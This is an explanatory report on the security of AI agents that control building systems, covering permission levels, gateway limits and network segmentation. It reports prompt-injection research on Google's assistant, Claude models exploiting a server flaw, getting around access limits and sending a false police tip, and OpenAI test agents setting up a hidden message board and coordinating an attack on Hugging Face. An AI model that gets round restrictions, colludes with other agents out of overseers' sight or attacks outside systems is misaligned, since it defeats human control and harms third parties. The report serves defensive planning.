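Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix it. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and programs that try to detect planted instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on real devices. The defences seem to have helped, since the researchers estimate that they reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

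In the invented block, the maintenance agent is more exposed to planted instructions than the energy agent. It reads manuals, contractors' emails and tenants' complaints, so anyone who can report a cold room can send it text. The energy agent can do most of its work with numbers. One precaution is to have the complaints system send the maintenance agent only a room number and a fault chosen from a fixed list, and send the full complaint to a person. The agent loses some useful detail, but there is very little room left for a planted instruction.

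### Working around a restriction

An agent may also get past a restriction even when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used other web services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool.

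Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic considers the impact of the known cases minimal and less severe than that of the security incidents it reported in July and September.

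These were tests and internal uses of a general-purpose model, so they don't show how often a building agent would behave this way. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. Although Anthropic knows its models better than any building owner could, it removed the access rather than rely on instructions alone.

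In a building, an energy agent might try to cool a room to 19°C when its gateway refuses any set point below 20°C. If the agent can also write to the schedule and the air damper, it may reach 19°C through one of them. Each command would be valid, and the agent would be pursuing the goal it was given, so the owner needs to consider all the points that affect a room as a group.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

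Nine agencies from seven countries have published joint, voluntary advice on these problems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses critical infrastructure, such as water and power. It covers language models and AI agents, and its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, fire control and physical access control.

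The first question in the guide is whether the owner needs AI at all or an established method would be enough. That question is reasonable for the warm fourth floor in the invented block. If the floor is warm because the schedule for its blinds ends too early, a technician can correct the schedule once, and no agent has to keep managing it.

Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies say this is because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and a language model can invent plausible but false information. An agent could still tell an engineer that a smoke fan is overdue for a test, but it should not decide whether the fan runs.

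For ordinary control, CISA advises owners to limit what AI can do without a person involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It also recommends setting safe operating limits for equipment, keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and testing AI systems on separate equipment before using them in a working plant.

This is more cautious than Noda's advice, which allows an agent full autonomy for low-risk corrections. The two are compatible if the owner defines "low-risk" strictly. An owner can reasonably let an agent change the set point in one meeting room on its own, since a mistake there makes a few people uncomfortable. A wrong command to a chiller can affect the whole building, so the owner can reasonably keep a person in charge of it.

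### Four levels of authority

An owner can give an agent one of four levels of authority over each point. The level should depend on the point, so the same agent may be free to adjust an office set point but only able to read a boiler temperature.

| Level | What happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent gets values but can't change them | No wrong command can reach the equipment | The agent may leak what it reads |
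| Recommend | A person reviews the advice and makes the change | Staff see mistakes before they have any effect | Slow, and staff may stop reading the advice |
| Write with approval | A person approves a command and the gateway sends it | Faster, with a check on each change | People may approve from habit |
| Write within limits | The gateway sends any command that passes fixed rules | Works at night and without delay | A wrong command that passes the rules takes effect |

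An agent can do much of its work with read access alone. Noda tells customers that read access is enough for continuous fault detection and diagnosis. It also recommends access to every point the building already collects, but the owner should be more selective. The energy agent, for example, needs temperatures and meter readings but not records of who opened which door. CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially if an outside company hosts them, and warns that network diagrams and asset inventories remain valuable to attackers for a long time.

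Reviewing an agent's recommendations is a good way to find out how it performs in a particular building. CISA suggests putting them through the process that staff already use to review changes. An engineer can mark each one as right, wrong or harmless, and after a month or two the owner will have evidence from the building itself, which a vendor's brochure can't provide.

It takes a long record to show that an agent rarely makes mistakes. If an agent makes 100 recommendations and none is wrong, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by n, with 95% confidence, after n cases without an error. At a 3% error rate, an agent that made 200 changes a day would get about six wrong. The rule assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so a good record in spring is weak evidence of how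 the agent will perform in the first heatwave.

The person approving a command has to see the command itself. An agent might summarize a command as "minor comfort adjustment on the fourth floor" when it changes the whole air handler. The approval screen should therefore get its information from the gateway and show the point's plain name, the old and new values, and when the change will end. If the agent alters the command after approval, the gateway should treat the altered command as a new request.

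If each approval request takes two minutes to review, 40 requests a day would take a member of staff 80 minutes. After several weeks of sensible proposals, that person will probably start to approve them without much thought. CISA similarly warns that staff can come to rely on AI and lose the skills they need when it fails. It is better to require approval only for a few important changes and use fixed limits for the small ones.

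Letting an agent write within limits suits points where every permitted value is acceptable. If a permitted value could cause real harm, the range is too wide or the point belongs at a different level of access.

### Where to put the limits

An instruction such as "never set a room below 20°C" is worth giving an agent, but it doesn't enforce the limit, because the agent can misread it or follow an injected instruction instead. Ordinary software in the gateway or controller should enforce the limit by checking each command against a fixed rule and rejecting any that break it.

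The agents must not be able to change those rules. In the framework from Jiang and colleagues, when the existing specialist agents can't complete a job, an optional function lets the coordinating agent create a new specialist with its own tools or add tools to an existing specialist's permitted list. This is convenient in a simulation, but in a building it would let the agents extend their own authority. The owner should ask whether a product has such a function, and keep the permission list under a separate login that only people use.

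The first limit is a list of points the agent may write to. The gateway should refuse writes to any other point, including points that a contractor adds later. Narrow tools can support this limit. A tool that can write any BACnet property allows thousands of mistakes, while one that accepts only a room from a list and a temperature allows very few. Jiang and colleagues found that complicated inputs often led agents to omit values or format them incorrectly, and they recommend simple tools with fixed choices. Narrow tools should therefore make an agent more reliable as well as safer.

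Each point then needs a range and a unit. A range of 20 to 24°C blocks a command of 72 from an agent using Fahrenheit and a command of 215 from one that omits the decimal point in 21.5. It can't block a command of 21°C sent to the wrong room.

A limit on the rate of change gives staff time to react and protects equipment from sudden demands. It doesn't suit equipment that is either on or off, such as a single-speed fan, which instead needs a minimum time between switches and a maximum number of starts per hour. The owner should also ask how often a controller can safely store a new set point, because some controllers keep set points in memory that wears out after many writes.

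### Priorities and the expiry of commands

BACnet's command priorities can also help keep people in charge of the agent. An output that supports them has 16 numbered slots, and the lowest-numbered slot in use takes precedence. The standard assigns slots 1 and 2 to manual and automatic life safety, 5 to critical equipment control, 6 to minimum on and off times, and 8 to a human operator. The site can assign the others.

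In the invented block, the normal schedule could use slot 16 and the energy agent slot 14. The agent could then override the schedule, and an operator's command in slot 8 would override both. The gateway should set the agent's slot, because nothing else on a basic BACnet network stops a program from using slot 1.

Many room set points have no priority slots, so a new value replaces the old one. Modbus registers work the same way. In KNX, the protection depends on the device. Some window-blind controllers, for example, have a safety position for high winds that blocks other commands. For points without priority slots, the gateway has to record the original value before the agent changes it.

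Commands also need an end time. A BACnet command normally stays in its slot until a program or person clears it, which could be months after the reason for it has gone. The gateway in the invented block could clear each of the energy agent's commands after two hours unless the agent renews it. It should also clear the agent's command when an operator overrides the same equipment, because the old command could otherwise take effect when the override ends.

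If the gateway fails, it can't clear the agent's commands. A timer in the controller is safer because it can cancel them when the gateway has been silent for, say, 30 minutes. Not every controller can do this, so it is worth checking before buying a replacement.

### Safety equipment and the return to local schedules

Some equipment should be isolated so that an agent cannot reach it, because a rule in the gateway is not enough protection. The owner of the invented block has already decided to isolate the stairwell smoke fan. The fire alarm, the emergency release on the doors and the lift's safety controls need to be isolated too.

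The devices that protect ordinary equipment should also be independent of the agents. A boiler normally has a separate cut-out that stops the burner if the water gets too hot, and an air handler in a cold climate may have a thermostat that stops the fan before a coil freezes. These devices must keep working whatever an agent, a gateway or the supervisory server sends. An engineer should test them before an agent gets permission to write to anything nearby.

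When an agent fails or someone turns it off, the building should go back to its local schedules. CISA recommends setting the thresholds for this in advance, such as a minimum level of performance. For the energy agent, the triggers could be a lost connection, several refused commands in a row, or a room that stays outside its permitted temperature range for half an hour.

The owner can test how the controllers return to their old schedules by disconnecting the agent on a quiet afternoon. The test should confirm that those schedules still exist and still suit the building, because perhaps nobody has looked at them since the agent took over. If dozens of fans start at the same moment, the controllers should return to their schedules a few at a time.

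### How much time a rate limit gives the operator

Suppose the energy agent may set a meeting room between 20 and 24°C, and may move the set point by no more than 0.5°C every 15 minutes. Crossing the full 4°C range takes eight steps, or two hours. If the gateway allows the first step immediately, the last one comes after an hour and 45 minutes.

Two hours is the best case, because a room normally starts near the middle of its range, at 22°C, and the agent can reach either end in four steps, or one hour. If the gateway sends an alarm after two steps in the same direction, the operator learns of the change after 30 minutes and has another 30 before the set point reaches its limit.

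That is long enough for the operator to look at the room's temperature history, phone someone in the room and ask the agent for its reasons. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses, and a cheap thermometer would be enough here. If the change makes no sense, the operator can override the set point and suspend the agent's key. The room's temperature will have changed less than the set point, because air and walls take time to cool.

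The limit doesn't help in this way at night if nobody is watching. A change that begins at 11 p.m. will reach the end of the range by midnight, and it may go unnoticed until a cleaner arrives at 6 a.m. The owner could send alarms to someone on call or set a narrower range for the hours when the building is empty.

A rate limit also slows down useful changes. Jiang and colleagues simulated pre-cooling, which means cooling a building early so that it needs less power at peak times. Lowering the set point by 2°C for two hours raised the building's use of its own solar power by 20.8%. Under the limit in the invented block, the agent would need an hour to lower the set point that far, so it would have to start earlier. For a change like this, it may be better to have a person approve the whole plan in advance.

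### Many small changes at once

Limits on individual rooms don't limit the total change across the building. If the block has 300 room set points and the agent lowers each from 22 to 20°C, it makes 1,200 changes in an hour, all within the rules. The chillers would run at full power, the electricity bill could include a charge for the new peak, and people throughout the building would be cold.

If a careless owner let an agent change all 12,000 points every 15 minutes, it could make 48,000 changes an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each change could check 360 an hour, so the block would need more than 130 reviewers. Most of the points are readings that no agent should be able to write to, which is another reason to keep the list of writable points short.

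Small changes can also do damage without adding up to a large one. An agent could alternately raise and lower a set point by 0.5°C every 15 minutes. The set point would never leave its permitted range, but the 96 changes a day would wear out valves and dampers.

The gateway therefore needs some limits that apply to the whole building. In the invented block, it might let the energy agent keep at most 20 rooms off their normal schedule at once, and reverse its own changes at most twice a day in any room. A separate check could pause the agent if the building's total electrical load went above a fixed level. The check should use a meter that the agent can't write to.

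These numbers are only examples, and the right limits depend on the building. If the limits are too strict, the agent will save little energy and its vendor will ask the owner to relax them. It is easier to start with tight limits and loosen them after a few months of good results than to tighten them after an accident.

If two agents could each move the same set point by 0.5°C every 15 minutes, together they could move it across the range in one hour instead of two. Separate gateways would not detect this, because each would count only its own agent's changes. The simplest solution is to let only one agent write to any given point.

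### What to agree with the vendors

Before the agents go live, the contracts should cover anything the owner can't control from the building. Noda suggests asking a vendor four questions, which are also worth asking Noda: which systems and software versions the vendor has connected to in real buildings, what level of access is the default, whether the owner can change that level later, and how an engineer can see and reverse each change.

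CISA also says the vendor should tell customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions. The owner should be able to turn AI features off and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. Each agent needs its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines.

For the invented block, the result might look like this:

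| Points | Energy agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperatures and equipment alarms | Read | Read |
| Electricity meters | Read | No access |
| Office set points | Write between 20 and 24°C, 0.5°C every 15 minutes | Recommend |
| Fourth-floor blinds | Write within limits | Recommend |
| Heating and cooling schedules | Write with approval | Recommend |
| Fans and valves, for tests | No access | Write with approval, one air handler at a time, for up to two hours |
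| Boiler | Recommend | Recommend |
| Door records | No access | No access |
| Stairwell smoke fan and fire alarm | No access | No access |

The two agents can affect each other even though they never write to the same point, for example when the maintenance agent tests a heating valve. The person who approves such a test should therefore suspend the energy agent's control of the valve's air handler until the test ends.

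The gateways enforce most of these permissions, so those permissions will fail if either agent can reach the controllers by another route, such as an operator's account on the supervisory server.

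## Dividing the network and placing the agent in it

An operator's account is one route around the gateways, and an undivided network creates many more. If all 400 devices in the invented block share one network, any machine on it can send a command to any controller, and most controllers will carry it out. The owner can remove most of these routes by segmenting the network, which means dividing it into zones and allowing only listed traffic between them.

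The number of sender-receiver pairs gives a rough measure of how much dividing the network helps. On one undivided network of 400 devices, each device can send messages to 399 others, which makes 400 × 399 = 159,600 pairs. In eight closed zones of 50 devices, each device can reach only 49 others, which makes 8 × 50 × 49 = 19,600 pairs, about 12% as many.

The gain is smaller if the zones are uneven. With one zone of 225 devices and seven of 25, 54,600 pairs remain, or 34% of the original number. Sixteen zones of 25 would cut the total to 9,600, but traffic between zones could flow in 240 directions instead of 56, and the owner would need a rule for each direction in use.

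The count gives every pair equal weight, although a laptop that can reach the boiler is far more dangerous than a lamp that can reach another lamp. Zones also can't be completely closed in a real building, because the supervisory server has to communicate with most of them.

### Zones, conduits and the official advice

The usual terms come from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs. A conduit is a controlled path between zones, such as a connection that lets the supervisory server read the meters and do nothing else. The owner can set a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against accidents and casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

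The fullest recent advice on conduits is *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's cybersecurity agency, NCSC, published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries. It describes goals rather than minimum requirements. In April 2026, CISA and other US agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Zero trust means that no person or device should get access merely because of its place on the network. On a divided network without zero trust, everything inside a zone is still treated as trustworthy.

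On 19 August, *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer, 2026) introduced a quick-start infographic of immediate steps for building owners with little money or staff.

NIST released a draft fourth revision of SP 800-82, its longer guide to OT security, on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. The draft adds building automation to the sectors it introduces and includes guidelines on zero trust and on protecting the systems that manage a network. The third revision, from September 2023, is still the latest final version, so a contract that requires "compliance with SP 800-82" should specify the revision.

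### Grouping the devices

The owner can first sort the inventory by function. Koranne (2025), in *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches*, recommends separating heating and ventilation, access control, lighting and lifts. But sorting by function alone would put the stairwell smoke fan in the same zone as the office ventilation, so the owner also has to consider what a wrong command could do. CISA recommends keeping safety systems separate from control systems.

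The cables limit where the network can be divided. Controllers on the same serial BACnet cable can't be in separate zones, because their messages to each other never pass through a firewall. The boundary has to be at the router where the cable ends. If an important fan shares a cable with ordinary room controllers, an electrician must move it to its own cable before it can be in a separate zone. On a KNX system, the couplers between lines can block messages to group addresses that aren't used on the next line.

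For the invented block, the zones might look like this:

| Zone | Equipment | Traffic allowed in |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Supervisory server and workstations | Readings and alarms from most other zones |
| Rooms and air handlers | BACnet controllers | Commands from the server and from the agents' gateways |
| Central plant | Boiler and chillers | Commands from the server |
| Lights and blinds | KNX devices | Commands from the server; blind positions from the energy agent's gateway |
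| Meters | Modbus meters and their gateway | Read requests from the server |
| Doors | Door controllers and access control server | None from the other zones |
| Safety | Fire alarm, smoke fan and lift safety controls | None; signals to other equipment travel over dedicated wires |
| Buffer | Copy of the building's readings | Readings from the server; read requests from the agents |
| Energy agent | Its gateway | Replies on connections that the gateway opens |
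| Maintenance agent | Its gateway | Replies on connections that the gateway opens |

The buffer zone, which network engineers call a demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a separate network between the equipment and everything outside. NCSC recommends copying a plant's historical data to a server there over a one-way link, so that outside systems can query the copy without contacting the equipment. Both agents could get most of their readings from this copy. It will be slightly out of date, so an agent that has just changed a set point may need its gateway to read the controller directly to confirm the change.

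### Listing the traffic and blocking the rest

For each connection between zones, the owner should record the sender, the receiver, the protocol, whether it reads or writes, the reason for it and who is responsible. The owner can draft this list from the recordings made for the inventory. But the recordings may include unneeded traffic, such as a contractor's forgotten program that still requests every point each night, and may miss traffic that is needed only in winter or when a backup server takes over.

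NCSC also wants a record of what the equipment would come to depend on through each new connection. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. In 2021, ransomware hit its billing and invoicing systems but not the equipment that ran the pipeline. The operators still shut the pipeline down because they could no longer safely monitor or measure the flow. In the invented block, the owner should check that the heating would keep running if the office network failed.

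Once the list is ready, the firewall should block everything that isn't on it. Enforcing this across the whole building at once would probably break something. It is safer to spend several weeks logging what the firewall would block and investigating each entry, then enforce the rules one zone at a time, starting with one where a mistake does little harm, such as the lights and blinds.

The simplest rules, which NCSC considers the minimum between zones, allow or block a message based on its addresses and port (the number that identifies a network service). One weakness in a building is that BACnet uses the same port for reading and writing, so a rule that lets a machine read a temperature also lets it change a set point.

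The other comes from how BACnet networks are joined. ASHRAE quotes Steven Bushby of NIST as saying that supervisory controllers often act as routers between the internet-protocol network and the cheaper network that serves the equipment. A message for any controller on the equipment network goes to the router's address first. If 50 room controllers sit behind one router, a simple rule that lets the energy agent's gateway reach one of them lets it reach all 50.

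A firewall that reads the contents of each message can solve both problems if it understands BACnet. It can let one gateway write to particular controllers and restrict everything else to reading. CISA describes rules as specific as a single point. If the building uses encrypted versions of its protocols, the inspecting device must decrypt the messages first. NCSC points out that an attacker who takes over such a device can read or alter everything that passes through it, so the owner has to protect it at least as well as the server.

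The boundary devices should also be new enough to receive updates. NCSC advises against using obsolete products to enforce security, so a 15-year-old BACnet router should not be the boundary of a zone. It can stay in service behind a modern firewall.

### Testing the boundaries

The boundaries between zones need to be tested, because a drawing of ten zones shows only the intended design. A technician can connect a laptop in the lighting zone and try to read one harmless value, such as an outdoor temperature, from a controller in the central plant. The attempt should fail, and the firewall should record it. The technician then repeats the test from other zones and in the opposite direction, because a rule can block traffic one way and allow it the other.

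The owner also needs to know that permitted traffic still gets through. An operator can change a set point, trigger a test alarm and check that both arrive. Tests need to include busy periods, since a firewall that works well in the afternoon may delay messages on a winter morning when all the air handlers start.

Finally, someone should disconnect each zone from the others for an hour, with a person ready to run the equipment by hand. CISA recommends that each zone be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. The test also often reveals equipment that no one knew depended on a server in another zone.

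### How many buildings follow the advice

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of buildings with undivided control networks. The closest evidence comes from consultants' assessments and from attacks on other kinds of sites.

Koranne's article draws on building assessments by Kroll, a risk consultancy. It describes default passwords, devices their makers no longer support, missing backups and little monitoring. Contractors often have remote access without strong password rules. Koranne recommends segmentation but doesn't list an undivided network among the weaknesses, and gives no percentages. Kroll sells such assessments, and its clients may differ from other building owners, perhaps because they already suspected a problem.

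The evidence from water systems is more direct. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that by October 2026 the attacks on US water systems had affected hundreds of sites in at least 12 states. Much of the affected technology was not separated from the rest of the network. But sites that attackers have got into probably have worse-divided networks than average, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. An industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, responded to the attacks by asking CISA for binding rules on federal agencies' equipment. The civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings.

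The article by Capra and colleagues cites two figures that seem to conflict. In a 2024 report, 98% of organisations that had suffered cyberattacks said their IT security incidents had also affected OT. But an estimated 37% of ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in 2023 affected both IT and OT, up from 27% in 2021. The figures may differ partly because the first counts organisations, each of which could have had many incidents, while the second counts attacks. "Affected" could also include a precautionary shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's, in which the attack may not have crossed from one network to the other. Neither figure is specific to buildings, but both suggest that security incidents in office systems often affect equipment that was supposed to be separate.

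### How a divided network joins up again

Divisions between networks also weaken after installation. CISA warns that "segmentation alone is not foolproof", because people bridge gaps between networks, configure switches wrongly and write rules that allow too much. Many buildings separate their zones with VLANs, which are switch settings that make one physical network behave like several. A wrong setting on a single socket can put a contractor's laptop in the same zone as the boiler.

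BACnet devices find each other by broadcasting requests, which ordinary internet-protocol routers don't pass on. Installers therefore set up relays to carry the broadcasts between parts of the network, and these relays need an opening in any firewall between them. An installer in a hurry may open the firewall to all BACnet traffic, which joins the zones on either side again. In the example of eight equal zones, one such opening between two zones adds 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 pairs, a quarter more than before. The owner should list every relay, remove any that nobody needs, and restrict the others to named addresses. Some relays also accept devices from outside the building's own networks, and the owner should turn this off unless there is a recorded reason for it.

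Contractors' remote access can bypass the divisions in a network. NCSC describes an undivided network in which a contractor who logs in to service one piece of equipment can reach all the others. In the best-known case, in 2013, attackers used a heating and ventilation contractor's access to enter the internal network of Target, the US retailer, and stole millions of credit card records. Koranne also mentions an attacker who claimed in 2021 to have reached the ventilation system of Boston Children's Hospital through a contractor, and who then tried to extort money from that contractor.

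Both agencies recommend a single, well-protected entry point for remote access. The contractor logs in to a machine in the buffer zone with a password and a second proof of identity, and that machine connects to the equipment. Access can be limited to agreed maintenance visits. In the invented block, the lift company could service its ordinary controls this way and keep the emergency telephone on a separate line. The owner could then disconnect the modem from the building network.

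The risk from shared servers is harder to notice. If the office and the building use the same login server, an intruder who steals an office administrator's password may be able to log in to the supervisory server too. CISA advises owners not to connect the office and building login systems directly. The same risk arises when one physical machine runs both office and building software, or when one backup system holds the passwords to both.

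A computer with two network cards can connect two zones and bypass the firewall between them. A facilities manager's computer might have one cable to the office network for email and another to the building network for the operators' screens. The computer may not pass traffic between the two networks by itself, but anyone who takes control of it can use both. An owner can find these machines by looking for two network cables during the inventory walk and by comparing the addresses on each computer. Wireless links need the same attention because, according to NCSC, an unsecured radio link may be missing from network diagrams.

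Threats can cross a boundary without a network connection. At one global manufacturer, Booz Allen traced 60% of cyber incidents of unknown origin to USB devices that insiders carried in. That is a single company, but contractors often bring controller programs on a memory stick, and they should have a way to scan it before they plug it in.

Good records slow this decay. *17 Steps to Securing Your Operational Technology and Supporting IT Infrastructure*, a checklist from the facility managers' association IFMA, calls for up-to-date network drawings and for documents that set out who connects, how and when. Temporary firewall rules should have an end date. The boundary tests should be repeated after every major contractor visit, because a rule that someone opened to fix a fault may still be open a year later.

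### Three positions for the agent

With the zones in place, the owner can decide where each agent's commands will enter the network. A direct connection to the controllers needs the least equipment. The agent's software runs on a machine inside the zone and sends commands to the controllers with no firewall in between. In a zone of 50 devices, that machine could command the other 49. Any limit would have to be in the controllers, and most old ones can't provide it. A direct connection may be acceptable on a test rack, but not in an occupied building.

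It is better for the agent to read data through the supervisory server, and some servers can limit and log an agent's actions as they would a human operator's. The agent should have its own account, with access only to the points it needs. It should also run on a different machine from the server, because software installed on a supervisory controller that doubles as a router might reach the controllers behind it without using the account.

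When an agent needs to send commands to controllers, the best choice is a gateway that sits in its own small zone and checks each command against limits the owner has set. The firewall separately checks that the command is going to a permitted controller. If the two products come from different makers, a single flaw is less likely to defeat both. An intruder who took over the energy agent's gateway could remove its temperature limits, but the firewall would still block commands to the boiler.

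NCSC describes gateways as high-value targets because many devices depend on them, and an insecure one can give an attacker a lasting foothold. The owner has to keep the gateway up to date and replace it before its maker stops supporting it. A simple building with a good supervisory server might reasonably do without a gateway if the agent only reads data.

NCSC goes further and advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over equipment. An energy agent both analyses and controls the building, so a strict reader could object to any agent that sends commands. A gateway under the owner's control meets much of this objection, because the agent can only submit requests and separate software decides whether to send them. The objection still partly holds because the gateway will send any request that passes its rules. The owner of the invented block has already limited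 both agents to recommendations for the boiler, where a bad command could be expensive.

NCSC recommends that equipment networks start every connection with outside systems themselves, so that the firewall never has to accept an incoming one. A gateway that opens its own link to the vendor's cloud follows this advice, but commands still arrive over that link. The firewall should therefore let the gateway connect only to the vendor's named addresses.

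### Separate identities and paths

Each agent in the invented block should have its own gateway, network address, key and firewall rules. The two gateways should not be allowed to connect to each other. The firewall can then let the energy agent's gateway move blinds and refuse the same command from the maintenance agent's. Anyone reading the logs can see which agent's gateway sent a command. If one vendor reports a break-in, the owner can cut off that agent and leave the other running, whereas on an undivided network the only safe response may be to disconnect the whole network from the outside.

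Separating the agents can be combined with NCSC's advice to use one shared entry point instead of building one for each supplier. Both agents' connections can pass through the same firewall, and separate gateways and rules can keep them apart behind it. A single entry point is easier to update and monitor than several, which a small facilities team may struggle to maintain.

The basic protocols let one machine copy another's address, so the owner should put each gateway in a zone of its own and tie it to one port on the switch.

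### What a divided network still allows

A firewall lets permitted traffic through regardless of why it was sent. If the energy agent mistakenly sends a command to cool the wrong room, or an intruder sends one using the agent's stolen key, the command still comes from the correct gateway along a permitted path. In both cases the building depends on limits on the commands themselves, so these limits should be just as strict in a well-divided network as in an undivided one.

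The supervisory server is a bigger weakness, because it has a permitted path to most of the zones. The figure of 19,600 pairs counts only direct connections. An intruder who goes from a blind controller to the server, and from there to the boiler, uses paths that the owner allowed. The owner can reduce this risk by restricting what the server may write to, keeping the doors on a separate server, and installing the server's updates before those of other devices. NCSC also advises that a computer used to manage a system should be at least as trustworthy as the system itself, so operators shouldn't read email on the workstation that controls the chillers.

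The vendors' cloud services can connect zones in a similar way. If both agents' vendors store their data under one cloud account that the owner set up, someone with the password to that account could reach both gateways, even though the gateways themselves are separate. Separate accounts with separate administrators would prevent this, although the owner may not find out that two vendors rely on the same hosting company.

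A shared server also connects the agents. If both have accounts on the supervisory server, the firewall allows each to exchange data with it, as their jobs require. One agent could then read a note, schedule or value that the other had written there, without any message passing directly between their zones.

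## Whether agents could communicate through a building's systems unnoticed

The owner will often want one agent to read what the other has written on a shared server. For example, the energy agent should know if the maintenance agent has recorded that a fan is broken. An exchange becomes a problem when the owner didn't agree to it and the staff can't see it. Three quite different kinds of interaction are also easy to confuse because they can look alike in a log.

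### Messages, unapproved channels and effects through the equipment

Approved messages travel by a route that the owner has set up. In the invented block, the maintenance agent might post a note that an air handler is under test until 3 p.m. on a list that the energy agent checks and the facilities manager can read. Some products contain several agents that pass work to each other, as the OptAgent prototype does. An owner who approves such a product should ask for a record of those exchanges too.

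An unapproved channel is a means of communication between agents that their operators neither set up nor permitted. The messages may be harmless, but the channel undermines the different permissions the owner gave each agent on the assumption that it works alone. For example, the energy agent could ask the maintenance agent to make a change that the energy agent's own gateway refuses. Every command in the logs would still come from an agent with permission to send it.

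Agents can also affect each other without sending messages, because they work on the same equipment. Suppose the maintenance agent suspects that a heating valve serving the fourth floor is stuck. A person approves a two-hour test but forgets to suspend the energy agent. The valve opens and adds 10 kilowatts of heat. The room controllers respond with more cool air, and the energy agent lowers the set points to help them, until the cooling removes heat as fast as the valve adds it. The rooms stay at about 22°C.

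In two hours, this wastes 20 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the chiller uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity to remove three of heat, it also wastes almost 7 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The maintenance agent finds that the rooms have hardly warmed up, concludes that the valve really is stuck and recommends an unnecessary replacement.

The log of that afternoon would show two agents acting on the same floor within minutes of each other, although neither had any information about the other. The weather can have a similar effect, since both agents will probably become busy at about the same time on the first hot day of the year. An owner who notices the agents acting at the same times should therefore look for a cause in the equipment or the weather before suspecting hidden messages.

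The remedies also differ. An owner should close an unapproved channel, but agents that work against each other through the equipment need more information about each other's actions. Cutting off all communication between them would make their conflict worse.

### No documented case in a building

There is no documented case of AI agents communicating through a building's systems without approval. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few buildings have had agents for long and an owner who never checks for such messages wouldn't find them. Academic work that predates today's AI agents showed that data can be hidden in building-control traffic and proposed preventing this with routers that filter traffic between devices at different security levels.

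The closest public evidence comes from AI companies' own tests. In 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work alone exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took more than two months to stop them.

### OpenAI's isolated agents

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and usually intends each agent to work without contact with the others. But in May, many of the agents could use the same internal service, which supplied them with software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message in that service to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this probably wouldn't work. Other agents started finding such notes the next day.

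Staff came across the activity several times without stopping it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a test whose agents were using the service as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

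Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though other staff had identified it eight days earlier.

Rebuilding the service erased the messages as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, and that model still tended to leave messages.

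Over the next few days, agents used the new board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day. Its responders then disabled 311 stores within the service that agents had used for messages.

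The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came after OpenAI's tools detected network scanning, an outage and unusual use of login credentials. None was about the messages themselves. If the agents had exchanged messages without scanning, overloading or attacking anything, they might have continued for much longer.

### What the outside review could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 63,000 were messages and 6,000 were files, and the researchers could not sort the remaining few thousand with certainty.

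More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

The message count is fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

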